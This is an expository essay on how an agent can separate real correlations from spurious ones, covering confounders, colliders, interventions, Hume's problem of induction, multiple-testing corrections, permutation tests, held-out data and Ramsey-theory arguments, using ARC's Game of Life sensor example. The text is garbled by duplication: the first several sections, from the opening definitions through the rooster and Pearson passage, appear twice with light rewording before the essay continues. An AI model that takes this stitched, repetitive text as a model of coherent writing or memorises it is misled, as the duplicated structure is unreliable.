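# How an agent can tell real correlations from spurious patterns in an environment it cannot see directly

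## How a pattern in an agent's observations can mislead

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions based on them, such as a foraging animal or a household robot. Its environment is the system that produces the observations. The agent never inspects how that system works. It has to use its past observations, and perhaps some ability to act, to build a model that predicts what comes next and helps it decide what to do.

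Any reasonably long record of observations contains patterns, which are regularities of any origin. Some patterns reflect how the environment works, but others are spurious, meaning that they do not reflect the relation they suggest. An agent that relies on spurious patterns will predict badly or act in ways that achieve nothing. Very different agents face this problem. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) points out that a robot in a kitchen, an economist modelling the national debt and an epidemiologist studying the spread of a disease must all track down causes from "limited actions and noisy observations".

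### Two sensors in an unknown world

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to make AI systems safe, gives a precise example of this problem in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which Paul Christiano posted in December 2022. It describes scientists in a small artificial world who know that world only through two sensors, A and B. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps and is silent on the rest. The scientists notice that B often fires exactly 100 steps after A, and they call this an A-B pattern.

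If the sensors were independent, A-B patterns would occur in 0.1% of 0.1% of timesteps, or 0.0001%. The actual rate is 0.01%, a hundred times higher. Over a million timesteps, A fires about 1,000 times, and B fires 100 steps later in about 100 of those cases, compared with about once by chance. A firing of A therefore raises the chance that B will fire 100 steps later from 0.1% to 10%.

The scientists correctly suspect that some object travels from A to B, but they don't know what it is. Their world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn "alive" or "dead" by simple fixed rules, and the sensors watch two cells 25 apart on a diagonal. An arrangement of five live cells called a glider moves one cell along the diagonal every four steps, so a glider that crosses A and meets no debris reaches B 100 steps later.

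ARC wanted a way to tell the A-B patterns that gliders cause from those with another origin. In its intended application, the glider stands for something like a person who is actually safe, and the other origin stands for tampering with the cameras. Telling the patterns apart is harder than establishing that the sensors are connected, because about one of the hundred A-B patterns in a million timesteps is a coincidence, and it looks just like the rest in the two sensors' reports.

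### Correlation, cause and intervention

Two events are independent if the probability that both occur equals the product of their separate probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) counts any two events that are not independent as correlated, and by that standard A and B clearly are. Statisticians also use a narrower measure, the linear correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to +1. This coefficient can be low even when a real mechanism links two events. For the two sensors, with B's record shifted by 100 steps, r is only about 0.1, because nine in ten firings of A lead to nothing at B.

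Two events are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know whether the third happened, knowing about one of them doesn't help you predict the other. Suppose gliders are the only link between the sensors. An observer who could see the grid and saw no glider on the diagonal would expect B to fire about 0.09% of the time, whether or not A had fired 100 steps earlier. In such a case, philosophers say that the glider "screens off" A from B.

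A causal graph is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws one for a gas grill, with arrows from the gas level and the igniter to the flame, and from the flame to how well the meat is cooked. What counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph leaves out the flame, the gas level becomes a direct cause of how well the meat is cooked.

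A confounder is a common cause of two quantities that can make them correlate even if neither affects the other, or distort the apparent effect of one on the other. In the sensor world, the glider is a confounder because it makes both A and B fire (A ← glider → B), so their correlation doesn't show that A's firing makes B fire. When a graph includes only A and B, scientists conventionally draw a double-headed arrow between them to show a suspected hidden common cause.

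An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If a grill's gas is on high, a cook could override the normal supply and burn just enough kerosene for a low flame. The meat would come out rare because it depends on the flame, but the gas level wouldn't change. The effects of an intervention follow the causal arrows only from cause to effect, so interventions can reveal the direction of causation even though correlations are symmetrical.

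### Where misleading patterns come from

Chance is the simplest source of misleading patterns. In all sixteen US presidential elections from 1940 to 2000, the party in power won if the Washington Redskins had won their last home game before the election, and lost if the team had lost. A fair coin would match sixteen results in a row once in 65,536 attempts, but people could have compared election results with a great many teams, games and other quantities. Someone who searches widely enough will find a match like this by chance. The rule failed in 2004, 2012 and 2016.

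Drift produces patterns that look far more convincing. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), the statistician Udny Yule compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. The coefficient r was +0.9512, although no mechanism connected the two quantities. Both had been falling for most of the period. The size of r therefore reveals little about whether a mechanism exists, since the two sensors do have one between them and their r is only 0.1.

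Drift needs its own category, separate from common causes, because two series can drift for entirely separate reasons and still correlate strongly. Some drifting series do share a cause, such as prices that all rise with inflation. Yule imagined an enthusiast who claimed that the progress of science had both emptied the churches and lengthened lives, and he rejected that explanation. He argued that time in itself is not a cause, and that the correlation was a fluke that would disappear if the two quantities were followed over a much longer period.

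When two things share a common cause, by contrast, the correlation between them is real, even if neither causes the other. In 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported that young children who slept with a light on were much more likely to become short-sighted. A later study at Ohio State University did not find that the light had this effect, but it did find that short-sighted parents were more likely both to have short-sighted children and to leave a light on. A correlation can also mislead about the direction of cause. Low cholesterol goes with higher mortality partly because cancer and some other diseases lower cholesterol and also kill. Someone who saw only the correlation might conclude that low cholesterol is itself dangerous.

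Selection differs from all of these because it affects which observations reach the agent. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* gives the example of someone who catches a hundred fish, all over six inches long, with a net that cannot hold smaller ones. They have learned nothing about smaller fish. Selection can also create a correlation between two quantities. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes a university that admits anyone with high academic ability, high sporting ability or both. Even if the two abilities are uncorrelated among applicants, they correlate negatively among students, because a student who is poor at sport must have been admitted for academic ability.

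The two sensors show how large this effect can be. Suppose A and B were independent, and the scientists saved storage by keeping only the cases in which A fired, or B fired 100 steps later, or both. A million timesteps would leave 1,999 cases. A fired in 1,000 of them, and B fired 100 steps later in just one of those. In the other 999, B fired but A did not. The stored cases would have an r of −0.999, and a scientist who had forgotten the storage rule might well conclude that A suppresses B. With the actual sensors, gliders included, the same rule would turn an r of +0.1 into one of −0.9.

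An agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed, can determine which cases it sees without anyone having planned it. If a maintenance robot inspects machines only when they are noisy or hot, every quiet machine it inspects will be hot.

Selection also complicates the usual remedy for confounding, which is to hold the confounder fixed, for example by comparing only children whose parents are equally short-sighted. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* contrasts a confounder with a collider, a variable that two others both cause, as both abilities cause admission. Holding a collider fixed can bias the result, just as failing to hold a confounder fixed can, and studying only the people who made it into the sample amounts to holding a collider fixed. Risk factors that are unrelated in the population can thus appear negatively related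 among hospital patients. An analyst who adjusts for every available variable may remove one spurious pattern and create another. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* warns that careful work on confounders does not protect against a badly selected sample.

### Patterns that vanish and patterns that fail in use

"Spurious" covers two failures that need different remedies. A pattern in the agent's observations may not exist in the environment, in which case it tends to vanish in new data, as the football rule did. Or the pattern may exist and be stable and useful for prediction, but fail when the agent acts on it.

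An agent can safely act in response to a reliable pattern, but it goes wrong when it tries to change the predicted quantity by changing a predictor that doesn't cause it. The standard example is the rooster that crows before sunrise. The crowing predicts sunrise very well, and more data will only confirm this. But if it caused the sunrise, Pearl observes, we could shorten the night by waking the rooster early. Similarly, a barometer's reading is a good reason to take an umbrella, but forcing the needle to "fair" won't stop the rain.

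Suppose the scientists in the sensor world could switch the cell at A to alive. In otherwise empty surroundings, a lone live cell dies on the next step, so nothing would travel towards B. The probability that B fires is 10% given that the scientists have seen A fire, but it stays at the background 0.1% given do(A fires). Their forecasts of B from A are accurate, but making A fire would not help them trigger B. Whether the A-B pattern is spurious therefore depends on what someone infers from it. It is sound evidence of a travelling object, but spurious as evidence that A's firing causes B to fire.

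The same problem arises in ordinary decisions. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie consider a shop manager who wonders how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect sales of dental floss. Records from past periods of high prices may not help. Perhaps toothpaste was scarce then and every shop had raised its price, whereas if only this shop raised its price now, customers could go to another one.

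A rooster's crow reliably precedes sunrise, but silencing the rooster would not stop the sun from rising. This seems to me a decisive reply to Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, who held that a table of how often two things occur together is the ultimate scientific description of their relation and called the category of cause and effect a fetish.

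## How a pattern in an agent's observations can mislead

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions based on them, such as a foraging animal or a household robot. Its environment is the system that produces the observations. The agent never sees directly how that system works. It has to use its past observations, and perhaps some ability to act, to build a model that predicts what comes next and helps it decide what to do.

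Any record of reasonable length contains patterns, or regularities of any origin. Some reflect how the environment works. Others are spurious, meaning they do not reflect the relation they suggest, and an agent that relies on them will predict badly or act without effect. Very different agents face this problem. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) compares a robot in a kitchen to an economist modelling the national debt and an epidemiologist studying the spread of a disease, because all three must track down causes using "limited actions and noisy observations".

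### Two sensors in an unknown world

*Finding gliders in the game of life*, which Paul Christiano posted in December 2022, gives a precise example of the problem in a small artificial world. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on making AI systems safe. Scientists in the example know their world only through two sensors, A and B, each of which fires on 0.1% of timesteps. They notice that B often fires exactly 100 timesteps after A, and they call this an A-B pattern.

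If the sensors were independent, the A-B pattern would occur in 0.1% of 0.1%, or 0.0001%, of timesteps. It actually occurs in 0.01%, which is 100 times as often. Over a million timesteps, A fires about 1,000 times, and B fires 100 steps later in about 100 of those cases, whereas coincidence would produce about one. A firing of A therefore raises the chance that B will fire 100 steps later from 0.1% to 10%.

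The scientists correctly suspect that some object travels from A to B, but they don't know what it is. Their world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn alive or dead by simple fixed rules, and their sensors watch two cells, A and B, that lie 25 apart on a diagonal. A glider, which is a certain arrangement of five live cells, moves one cell along the diagonal every four steps, so a glider that crosses A and meets no debris reaches B 100 steps later.

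ARC wanted a way to distinguish the A-B patterns that gliders cause from those with some other origin. This is harder than establishing that A and B are connected. Of the hundred A-B patterns in a million timesteps, about one is a coincidence, and it looks the same as the rest in the two sensors' readings. In the application ARC had in mind, the glider stands for something like a person who is actually safe, and the other origin stands for tampering with the sensors.

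### Correlation, cause and intervention

Two events are independent if the probability that both occur equals the product of their separate probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) counts any two events that break this rule as correlated, and A and B clearly are by that standard. Statisticians also use a narrower measure, the linear correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to +1 and can be low even when a real mechanism connects the two events. For the two sensors, with B's record shifted by 100 steps, r is only about 0.1 because nine in ten firings of A lead to nothing at B.

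Two events are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know whether the third happened, neither helps you predict the other. Suppose gliders are the only link between the sensors. An observer who could see the grid and saw no glider on the diagonal would expect B to fire about 0.09% of the time, whether or not A had fired 100 steps earlier. Philosophers would say the glider "screens off" A from B.

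A causal graph is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a gas grill, arrows run from the gas level and the igniter to the flame, and from the flame to the state of the meat. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph leaves out the flame, the gas level becomes a direct cause of the state of the meat.

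A confounder is a common cause of two quantities that makes them correlate even though neither affects the other, or that distorts the apparent effect of one on the other. In the sensor world, the glider makes both A and B fire (A ← glider → B), so it confounds any claim that A's firing makes B fire. A graph that includes only A and B can still show a hidden common cause, by convention as a double-headed arrow between them.

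An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If a cook overrides the grill's controls and forces the flame to low while the gas is on high, the meat comes out rare because it depends on the flame, but the gas stays on high. The effects of an intervention run only forward along the causal arrows, whereas a correlation has no direction.

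### Where misleading patterns come from

Chance is the simplest source of misleading patterns. In all sixteen US presidential elections from 1940 to 2000, the party in power won if the Washington Redskins had won their last home game before the election, and lost if the team had lost. Sixteen flips of a fair coin would match the election results this well only once in 65,536 attempts on average. But people could have compared the results with many other teams, games and quantities, and someone who searches widely enough will find a match like this between unrelated things. The rule failed in 2004, 2012 and 2016.

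Drift produces patterns that look much stronger. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, the statistician Udny Yule (1926) compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate, year by year from 1866 to 1911, and found a correlation coefficient r of +0.9512. The two quantities were unconnected, but both had been falling for most of the period. The size of r is therefore a poor guide to whether a connection is real, since the two sensors have a mechanism behind them and an r of only 0.1.

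Drift needs its own category, separate from common causes, because two series can drift for entirely separate reasons and still correlate strongly. Some drifting series do share a cause, such as prices that all rise with inflation. Yule imagined an enthusiast arguing that the progress of science had both drawn couples away from church weddings and lowered the death rate. He rejected this explanation, arguing that time in itself is not a cause and that the correlation was a fluke that would disappear if the two quantities were followed over a much longer period.

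A correlation can also be real but misleading because the two things share a common cause. In 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported that young children who slept with a light on were much more likely to become short-sighted. A later study at Ohio State University did not find that the light had this effect, but it did find that short-sighted parents tended to have short-sighted children and were more likely to leave a light on. An agent can also get the direction of a cause backwards. Low cholesterol is associated with higher mortality, partly because cancer and some other diseases lower cholesterol and also kill. An agent that saw only the correlation might wrongly take it as evidence that low cholesterol is dangerous.

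Selection can mislead an agent by determining which observations reach it. In an example from *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, someone catches a hundred fish, all over six inches long, with a net that cannot hold smaller ones. The catch therefore gives no information about smaller fish. Selection can also create a correlation. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes a university that admits anyone with high academic ability, high sporting ability or both. Even if the two abilities are uncorrelated among applicants, they correlate negatively among students, because a student who is poor at sport must have been admitted for academic ability.

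The two sensors show how strong this effect can be. Suppose A and B were independent, and the scientists saved storage by keeping only the cases in which A fired, B fired 100 steps later, or both. A million timesteps would leave 1,999 cases. A would have fired in 1,000 of them, and B would have followed in only one of those. In the other 999, B would have fired without A. The stored cases would have an r of −0.999, and a scientist who had forgotten the storage rule might well conclude that A suppresses B. With the actual sensors, gliders included, the same rule would change r from +0.1 to −0.9.

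An agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, can also select which cases it observes. A maintenance robot that inspects machines only when they are noisy or hot will find that every quiet machine it inspects is hot.

Selection also complicates the usual remedy for confounding, which is to hold the confounder fixed, for example by comparing only children whose parents are equally short-sighted. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* contrasts a confounder with a collider, a variable that two others both cause, as both abilities cause admission. Leaving a confounder uncontrolled can bias the result, but so can holding a collider fixed. Studying only the people who made it into the sample amounts to holding a collider fixed, so risk factors that are unrelated in the population can appear negatively related among hospital patients.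 An analyst who adjusts for every available variable may therefore remove one spurious pattern and create another. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* warns that careful work on confounders does not protect against a badly selected sample.

### Patterns that vanish and patterns that fail in use

A pattern can be spurious in two ways, which need different remedies. It may not exist in the environment, in which case it tends to vanish in new data, as the football rule did. Or it may exist, be stable and help with prediction, but fail when the agent acts on it.

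An agent can safely respond to a pattern that predicts an outcome without causing it, but it goes wrong if it tries to change the outcome by changing the predictor. The standard example is the rooster that crows before sunrise. The crowing is an excellent predictor, and more data will only confirm that. But Pearl observes that if the crowing caused the sunrise, we could shorten the night by waking the rooster early. Similarly, a barometer reading is a good reason to take an umbrella, but forcing the needle to "fair" does not stop the rain.

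The sensor world gives a numerical example of this difference. Suppose the scientists could switch the cell at A to alive. In otherwise empty surroundings, a lone live cell dies on the next step, so nothing would travel towards B. The probability that B fires is 10% when the scientists see A fire, but it stays at about the background 0.1% when they make A fire themselves, written do(A fires). They can therefore use A to predict B, but triggering A would not make B more likely to fire. Whether the A-B pattern is spurious depends on what someone infers from it. It is sound evidence of a travelling object, but spurious as evidence that A's firing causes B's.

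The same problem arises in ordinary decisions. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie consider a shop manager who wonders how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect sales of dental floss. Records from past periods of high prices may be no guide. Perhaps toothpaste was scarce then and every shop had raised its price, whereas now customers could buy it at another shop.

A table of how often the rooster's crowing and the sunrise occur together would look the same whether or not the crowing caused the sunrise. But if someone woke the rooster at midnight and it crowed, the sun would rise early only if crowing caused sunrise. This difference is hard to reconcile with the view of Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, who held that such a table is the ultimate scientific description of how two things are related and called the category of cause and effect a fetish.

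Patterns caused by drift or selection fall between the two failures. Two drifting variables will keep correlating in new data as long as both trends last, which may be decades. Selection is worse because new data from the same source will reproduce the pattern indefinitely. Each year's intake at the university, for example, will show the same negative correlation. Repeating an observation therefore helps rule out chance but does little to correct a fault in how the observations arise.

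### Why no finite record settles the matter

A pattern that has held throughout a long record can still vanish. David Hume argued in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) that logic alone cannot justify an inference from what an agent has observed to what it has not. Past experience, he wrote, gives direct information about "those precise objects only, and that precise period of time". Bread has nourished us until now, but it does not logically follow that the next loaf will.

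Hume considered two kinds of argument that might justify expecting past patterns to continue. One is demonstration, as in geometry, which proves a claim by showing that its opposite is contradictory. But there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes course, and anyone can conceive of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. The other argues from experience that nature will stay regular because it has been regular so far. This assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what the argument is supposed to show. Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle and presents Hume's argument as a dilemma, since demonstration cannot establish the principle and experience can support it only in a circle.

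An agent could see the A-B pattern many times over a billion timesteps and then never see it again. The laws of its world would not have to change, because a piece of stable debris could settle on the diagonal between the sensors and stop every glider that came along.

Henderson finds no agreement among philosophers on how to reply. Kant held that we can know some general truths about the world, including truths about causation, independently of experience. Others try to show by pure reasoning only that the conclusion is probable, which Hume's point about contradiction does not rule out. Others deny that a belief needs a chain of reasoning behind it to be justified. A significant number accept that the problem has no solution. Hume attributed the inference to custom, and thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience.

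He also asked what reasoning lets us draw a firm conclusion from a hundred similar trials but hardly any from one, when each of the hundred is just like the first. A statistician can answer by assuming something about how the observations arise, for instance that each is a separate draw from the same unchanging source. Under that assumption, a hundred trials do carry more weight than one. But the assumption has to come from outside the calculation, and it can be false, as it was for the correlation between marriage and mortality. The ordinary test, which takes each year's figure to be independent of the last, put the odds against that correlation arising by chance at many millions to one.

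## Testing whether a pattern is more than chance

Suppose each timestep in the sensor world is an independent draw, an assumption that failed for Yule's marriages and deaths. An agent can then calculate what chance alone would produce. To do this it needs a null model, which describes what the data would look like if the pattern being tested were due to chance alone. For sensors A and B, the null model is that each fires at random on 0.1% of timesteps, regardless of what the other does.

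Under this null model, the expected number of A-B events (single instances of the A-B pattern) over 100,000 timesteps is 0.1. The scientists see about ten. The probability of seeing ten or more under the model is about 2.5 in 10^17. This is a p-value, meaning the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as strong as the one observed. The probability that the pattern is a fluke also depends on how plausible the pattern was to begin with, though people often confuse the two.

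The calculation that makes chance look so unlikely assumes the scientists picked one pair of sensors and one delay before they looked at the data. An agent in a new environment usually doesn't know which pair to pick, so it tries a great many.

### What a wide search turns up

An agent with 1,000 sensors that tests every ordered pair at every delay from 1 to 1,000 timesteps has about a billion candidate patterns to check. Suppose each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps, independently of the others. The table shows how many candidates would still look connected after 100,000 timesteps.

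| Events for a single candidate | Candidates that reach this by chance |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | 4.7 million |
| 3 or more | 155,000 |
| 4 or more | 3,800 |
| 5 or more | 77 |
| 6 or more | 1.3 |
| 7 or more | 0.02 |
| 10 or more | 0.00000003 |

Five events is fifty times the expected number, which would be very strong evidence if the pair had been chosen in advance. In this search it is almost no evidence, because 77 unconnected pairs also reach five. Ten events remain convincing even after a billion attempts. The football rule is much less convincing. Its match had a one-in-65,536 chance, so we should expect to find one such match by chance among 65,536 candidates, and 256 teams with 256 statistics each would supply that many.

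A similar calculation works for the correlation coefficient r. Take one target quantity and m candidate predictors, none of them related to it, with n samples of each. Under the null model, the measured r for each candidate scatters around zero in roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above the middle is very roughly e^(−z²/2), so about m × e^(−z²/2) candidates will get that far by luck. The luckiest should sit near the point where this number falls to one. Solving for z gives √(2 ln m), and so

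largest chance r ≈ √(2 ln m / n).

With 100 samples, the formula gives 0.37 for a thousand candidates, 0.53 for a million and 0.64 for a billion. These values are somewhat high (the average for a thousand candidates is nearer 0.32), but the scale is about right. With 10,000 samples, the formula gives 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 for the same three searches.

The number of samples an agent needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so an agent that can wait for more data can search much more widely. To keep the largest chance correlation down to 0.1, it needs about 1,400 samples for a thousand candidates and about 4,100, or three times as many, for a billion.

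The bell curve describes rare events poorly, though. For a billion candidates and 100,000 timesteps, the formula gives 0.02 as the largest r expected by chance. The table implies that one or two unconnected pairs will reach six events, an r of about 0.06. An agent that used 0.02 as its cut-off would accept every pair with at least three events, including about 155,000 false patterns.

### Corrections for the number of candidates

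The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the risk of error the agent will tolerate by the number of candidates. If the agent accepts a 5% risk of letting even one false pattern through and tests a billion candidates, each must have a p-value below 5 in 10^11. This works because the probability that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not they are independent. In the sensor world, the threshold is seven events. If the agent had applied the 5% standard to each candidate separately, the threshold would have been two events, and it would have accepted 4.7 million false patterns.

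A threshold this strict also misses many weak but real patterns. Suppose 2,000 of the billion candidates are real links half as strong as the one between A and B, so that each produces five events on average. Only about 480 of them will reach seven, so failing the test is only weak evidence against a link. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1990) thought his profession was far too relaxed about this problem. He compared relying on a study with a 60% chance of detecting what its theory predicts to a chemist using test papers from a jar, knowing that 40% of them will give the wrong answer.

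A gentler approach is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted patterns that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, goes like this for a target of 10%:

1. Rank all m candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Compare the p-value in position k with 10% × k/m, a limit that loosens further down the list.
3. Find the last candidate that falls within its limit, and accept it together with everything ranked above it.

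With the 2,000 weak links, this lowers the threshold from seven events to five. The agent accepts about 1,120 real links and 77 false ones, so around 6% of its list is wrong, though it doesn't know which links those are. The guarantee also holds only if the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain ways.

Which correction is better depends on how the agent will use the patterns it accepts. If it will check each one before relying on it, a list with some errors and twice as many real links is clearly better. If it will act on each one immediately and mistakes would do serious harm, Bonferroni makes more sense. If it can keep watching, it may not have to choose, because over a million timesteps each weak link would produce about 50 events, while chance would seldom produce more than 12 for any of the billion candidates.

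### Shuffling the record

Both corrections need p-values, which an agent may not know enough about its environment to calculate. A permutation test gets the null model from the data instead. Suppose the agent wants to know which of the other 999 sensors, at which delay, best predicts sensor B. It finds the best match and notes the number of events in it. Then it shuffles the timesteps in B's record, which keeps the number of firings but destroys any real relation to the other sensors. It runs the entire search again on the shuffled record, notes the new best match, and repeats the shuffle and search 999 times.

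The agent then counts how many shuffled records had a match at least as good as the real one's. In a search of about a million candidates, the best match in a shuffled record will usually have four events. A real match with ten events would beat all 999 shuffles, which gives a p-value of 1 in 1,000, the smallest that 999 shuffles can produce.

The agent repeats the whole search on each shuffled record, so it doesn't have to count its candidates. This helps when candidates overlap. If 200 sensors all watch the same patch of the grid, a Bonferroni correction treats them as 200 separate chances of a fluke. The permutation test preserves the similarity between their records, so its threshold accounts for the overlap. But the agent has to repeat everything it did to find the pattern, including any decision to drop odd readings or try another measure. Shuffling is also valid only if observations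 don't depend on earlier ones, since otherwise it destroys trends and runs in the original record.

### Held-out data, and how it wears out

Another remedy is to split the record. The agent searches one part freely, then tests whatever it found on a part it has never looked at. In the sensor world, a search of the first 100,000 timesteps might leave it with A-B and 77 flukes, all with at least five events. Over the next 100,000, the expected count for each fluke falls back to 0.1 events. The odds are about two to one against any of the flukes occurring even twice, whereas A-B should occur about ten times again. The agent now has to correct for 78 candidates instead of a billion. The drawback is that it has only half its data during the search, when weak patterns are hardest to detect.

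This protection lasts only as long as the held-out part has no influence on the search. If an agent tries 1,000 random guessing rules on a held-out set of 100 coin flips, the best rule will get about 66 right. If the agent then chooses that rule and reports 66% accuracy, it has made the held-out set part of the search, and the rule will average 50% on new flips.

The agent can get a much more misleading score by combining the rules. Suppose it never sees the 100 outcomes, only each rule's score. It reverses every rule that scored below 50, which leaves 1,000 rules that are right about 54% of the time on these particular outcomes. If it then takes a majority vote of these rules, their errors largely cancel out and the vote gets about 99 of the 100 right, but it is still worthless on new data. An agent can do a slower version of the same thing without any dishonesty, by repeatedly adjusting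 its model, checking the held-out score and keeping the changes that raised it.

The safest rule is to use a held-out set only once, at the end. If the agent has to check it more often, it can round the scores or add random noise to them, so that each check reveals less about the held-out data. An agent that is still receiving observations has an easier option than a scientist with a fixed archive, because it can wait for new data.

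### Patterns that no database can avoid

*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) argues mathematically against the claim that correlation would make scientific theories unnecessary. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, made that claim in 2008, writing that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". The paper relies mainly on Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure must be before some regularity becomes unavoidable.

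In the classic example, any party of six people must include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other. Each guest either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. If a guest knows three, then either two of those three know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with the guest, or all three are strangers to each other. The same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped.

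A long enough stream of readings must also contain regular patterns, even if the data come from dice or coin flips. The eight-digit string 01100110 has no three equal digits at equal spacing, but adding either a 0 or a 1 to the end creates such a triple, and every other string of nine zeros and ones contains one too. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to any finite number of symbols and any number of equally spaced matching symbols, provided the string is long enough. Ramsey's theorem does the same for relations among any number of variables. Calude and Longo therefore conclude that a large database contains regularities that come from its size alone, and that someone who looks for correlations will find them.

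The proof is sound, but it shows only that some pattern must appear, not which one, as Calude and Longo acknowledge. A nine-digit binary string has 16 sets of three equally spaced positions, and at least one set must contain three equal digits. But if the agent names one set in advance, such as positions 1, 5 and 9, a random string will have equal digits there only a quarter of the time. The theorem is an extreme case of searching many candidates, and naming the pattern beforehand protects against spurious matches here as well as it does in any other search.

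The databases also have to be enormous. For a progression of k equal digits in a binary string, the limit that Calude and Longo quote as proven is a tower of exponentials, and the conjectured limit is 2^(k²), which is about 10^120 digits for k = 20. By chance alone, a random string of only about 4,500 digits should contain one such 20-digit progression on average. *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), which restates the argument informally, concedes that the number of data points it requires is "truly 'huge'". In any record that a real agent could hold, flukes come from searching through many possible patterns, and the ordinary corrections account for this.

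Calude and Longo also argue that most correlations are spurious, in the sense that they appear in a randomly generated database. Their argument rests on a count of strings, which shows that nearly all possible strings are random, meaning that they can't be compressed much. For example, fewer than one in 10^82 strings of 2,048 bits can be shortened by 13.6%. They chose 13.6% because, according to a benchmark they cite, good compression software achieves about that on average with real files. But this seems to weaken their conclusion, because if real files can routinely be compressed that much, they are not typical strings, and counting all possible databases is a poor guide to the ones an environment actually produces. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, credit Calude and Longo with proving that false correlations outgrow true ones as a data set gets larger. However, the proof doesn't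 count true correlations, and for a fixed set of candidates, a longer record makes chance correlations smaller.

### Measuring against the unavoidable minimum

The minimum amount of spurious correlation that any large dataset must contain might serve as a benchmark. Pawliuk and Waddell (2017), in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, try this with a theorem that Goodman proved in 1959. If every pair in a large group is joined by a red or a blue line, at least about 25% of the triangles will have sides of a single colour, however the colours are chosen. Pawliuk and Waddell propose that only an excess over this minimum is potentially meaningful.

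Pawliuk and Waddell first apply the method to 16 votes by the 435 members of the US House of Representatives in 1984. They draw a red line between two members who voted differently at most a set number of times, and a blue line otherwise. They vary that number and record the share of single-colour triangles each time. The share never falls below 46% among Republicans or 40% among Democrats, but for the whole House it drops to 27%, close to the minimum possible.

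Either near-random voting or strong polarisation could explain that 27% for the House as a whole. In a chamber with two equal parties, where members always vote with their own party and against the other, only triangles within a party have sides of one colour. These make up a quarter of all triangles, the same share expected if the lines were coloured by coin flips. A test can detect only the kinds of structure that its measure responds to, so an agent that fails to reject chance hasn't shown that chance is at work.

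Pawliuk and Waddell's second example links each of 214 countries to its five largest import partners and five largest export partners. Here 85% of triangles have a single colour, far above the 24.7% minimum, and nearly all of these consist of three countries with no strong trade links between them. Yet their test gives a p-value of 0.25, so they can't reject randomness.

The reported counts help explain this. There are 1,363 links among 22,791 possible pairs, or about 6%. If those links fell at random, three countries would have no link between them about 83% of the time, so 85% is unremarkable. The 25% minimum is the wrong benchmark for a network with so few links. But triangles of three strongly linked countries make up 0.2% of the total, about ten times the 0.02% expected from random links. The excess might reflect regional trading blocs, or only that a few countries trade with nearly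 everyone (China has 162 links). Distinguishing between these explanations would require a null model that keeps each country's number of links and shuffles only where they go.

### Does it matter when the agent thought of it?

Naming a pattern in advance guards well against flukes, which suggests that a successful prediction is better evidence than a pattern fitted afterwards. Philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1840s. William Whewell held that a theory can't correctly predict something surprising by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should carry no special weight with scientists.

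The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that makes Whewell's side attractive. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down the same 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both hold the same theory about the same flips, yet almost everyone would trust the second person's prediction of the last flip more. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct guesses are so unlikely that this person must have some reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. The second person's advantage nearly vanishes, because anyone can see a reason to expect the next result. This suggests that the timing of a prediction matters only as evidence of something else, such as a reliable method.

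John Maynard Keynes went further and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason is what makes the hypothesis more credible. The sensor world supports his view, because the probability that a link is real depends on how plausible it was beforehand and not on when the agent first thought of it. Suppose the agent finds a pair with five or more events. A link half as strong as A-B would produce that many 56% of the time and an unconnected pair about 8 times in 100 million, so the evidence favours a link by roughly 7 million to one. If only ten such links exist among the billion candidates and the agent has no idea which, the pair still has only about a 7% chance of being real. If the agent had good grounds to give this pair a one-in-ten chance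 beforehand, it can now be practically certain that the link is real.

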